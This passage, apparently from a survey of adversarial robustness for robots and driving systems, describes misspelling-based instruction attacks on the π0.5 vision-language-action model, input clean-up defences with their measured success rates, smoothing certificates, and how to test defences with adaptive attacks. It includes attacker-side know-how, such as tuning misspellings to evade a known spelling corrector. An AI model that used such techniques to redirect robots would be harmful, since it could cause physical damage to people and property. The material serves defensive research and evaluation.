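The text attack on robots described earlier uses small misspellings, such as "staove" for "stove". *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* traces the attack's effect to the misspelled word. When the team replaced the π0.5 model's internal values for that word with those for the correct spelling, the robot's first actions no longer resembled the attacker's task. Making the same change to other words, such as "put" or "bowl", had little effect.

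The team then cleaned up each instruction before π0.5 received it. The last column shows how much of the robot's normal success rate remained.

| Clean-up | Attack success | Normal success retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardising character codes | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Standardising spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correcting spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
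| Replacing the instruction with the nearest known task | 7.4% | 94.2% |

Mapping every instruction to a known task works best because the model then receives only instructions from an approved list, and the attacker can at most change which one it receives. But the robot can then perform only the tasks on the list, which loses much of the benefit of a model that understands ordinary language.

The attacks in this test do not appear to have been optimised against the clean-up. An attacker who knew which spelling corrector the robot used could search for misspellings that it leaves alone or changes to the wrong word. Cleaning up the text also would not stop an attack on the camera images.

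### Guarantees over a whole rollout

Randomised smoothing can also provide a proof, at least for a single prediction. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer with probability p when the defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. If the attacker adds a perturbation of Euclidean length r, the probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 99%, the guarantee is 91% if r equals σ and 63% if r is twice as large.

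A defender could certify each of a robot's actions in this way, but each certificate covers only the camera image for which the defender computed it. If one action changes, the robot may reach states that no certificate covers. Certifying every action is also stricter than necessary, because a robot can often recover from a wrong move.

The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation before the defender draws the noise. In a rollout, the attacker can see the noise's effect and adapt. Suppose the noise sends a gripper left around an obstacle in half the runs and right in the other half, and the attacker needs opposite perturbations in the two cases. A perturbation fixed in advance would work half the time, but an attacker who watches the gripper can always choose the one that works.

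Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) address this problem in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation, and the guarantee covers the total reward of the run, whatever happens to individual actions. They proved that the bound still holds when each perturbation depends on everything that has happened so far. For a task that either succeeds or fails, p becomes the success rate with noise but no attack, and r becomes the length of all the perturbations in the run taken together:

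r = √( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² )

An attacker who spreads this budget evenly over 100 steps can use only a tenth of it in each.

The same bound can limit a targeted attack. Suppose that, with noise but no attack, the bowl ends up on the attacker's plate in 0.1% of runs. An attack with r equal to σ can then raise that rate to at most 1.8%. A target that is very unlikely by chance is therefore easier to rule out than failure in general.

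For camera images, however, the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 12.2, and making the same change to several frames gives a longer one. Even with σ at 12.2, the added noise would make everything in the picture unrecognisable.

### Testing a defence properly

Withstanding plain PGD is weak evidence of robustness, because a system that does so may still fail against a slightly different attack. A sound test also varies the loss, the set of allowed perturbations, the compute and the measure of success, and runs the system in a closed loop.

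The loss should reflect the harm that matters, such as a collision. On the GTRS-Dense planner, PGD caused almost no extra collisions until Bouzidi and colleagues replaced the training loss. Trying several losses is best, because no single loss was strongest on every segmentation network.

The allowed set should include everything a real attacker could do and exclude what is physically impossible. A set that is too narrow makes the defence look stronger than it is, while the defender may spend effort on paths that no car can drive if the set is too wide.

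TRACO's results show that an attack tuned only on recorded data can make a robot look safer than it is. Closed-loop tests matter even when they make an attack look weaker. In driving simulations by Cao and colleagues, a rule-based planner collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it committed to a single six-second plan, but in 12 when it replanned every half second, because it could correct some of its mistakes.

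One adversarially trained segmentation network looked fairly robust after 10 steps of PGD but not after 100. To check whether an attack has had enough compute, testers can keep adding steps and random restarts until the result stops changing. They should also run an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it does more damage than PGD, the defence may only be hiding useful gradients, and PGD's failure is weak evidence that no harmful inputs exist.

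The success measure should match the attacker's goal. For an untargeted attack, the measure may be the collision rate or the share of failed tasks. For a targeted attack, it is the share of runs that reach the whole target, reported separately from the share that merely fail.

Finally, the attacker in the test should know the defence and optimise against it. The blur-based detector looked nearly perfect until Xiao and colleagues attacked it this way. Testers should also report how much the defence reduces normal performance, since a network can look less sensitive to attacks because its forecasts were poor even without one.
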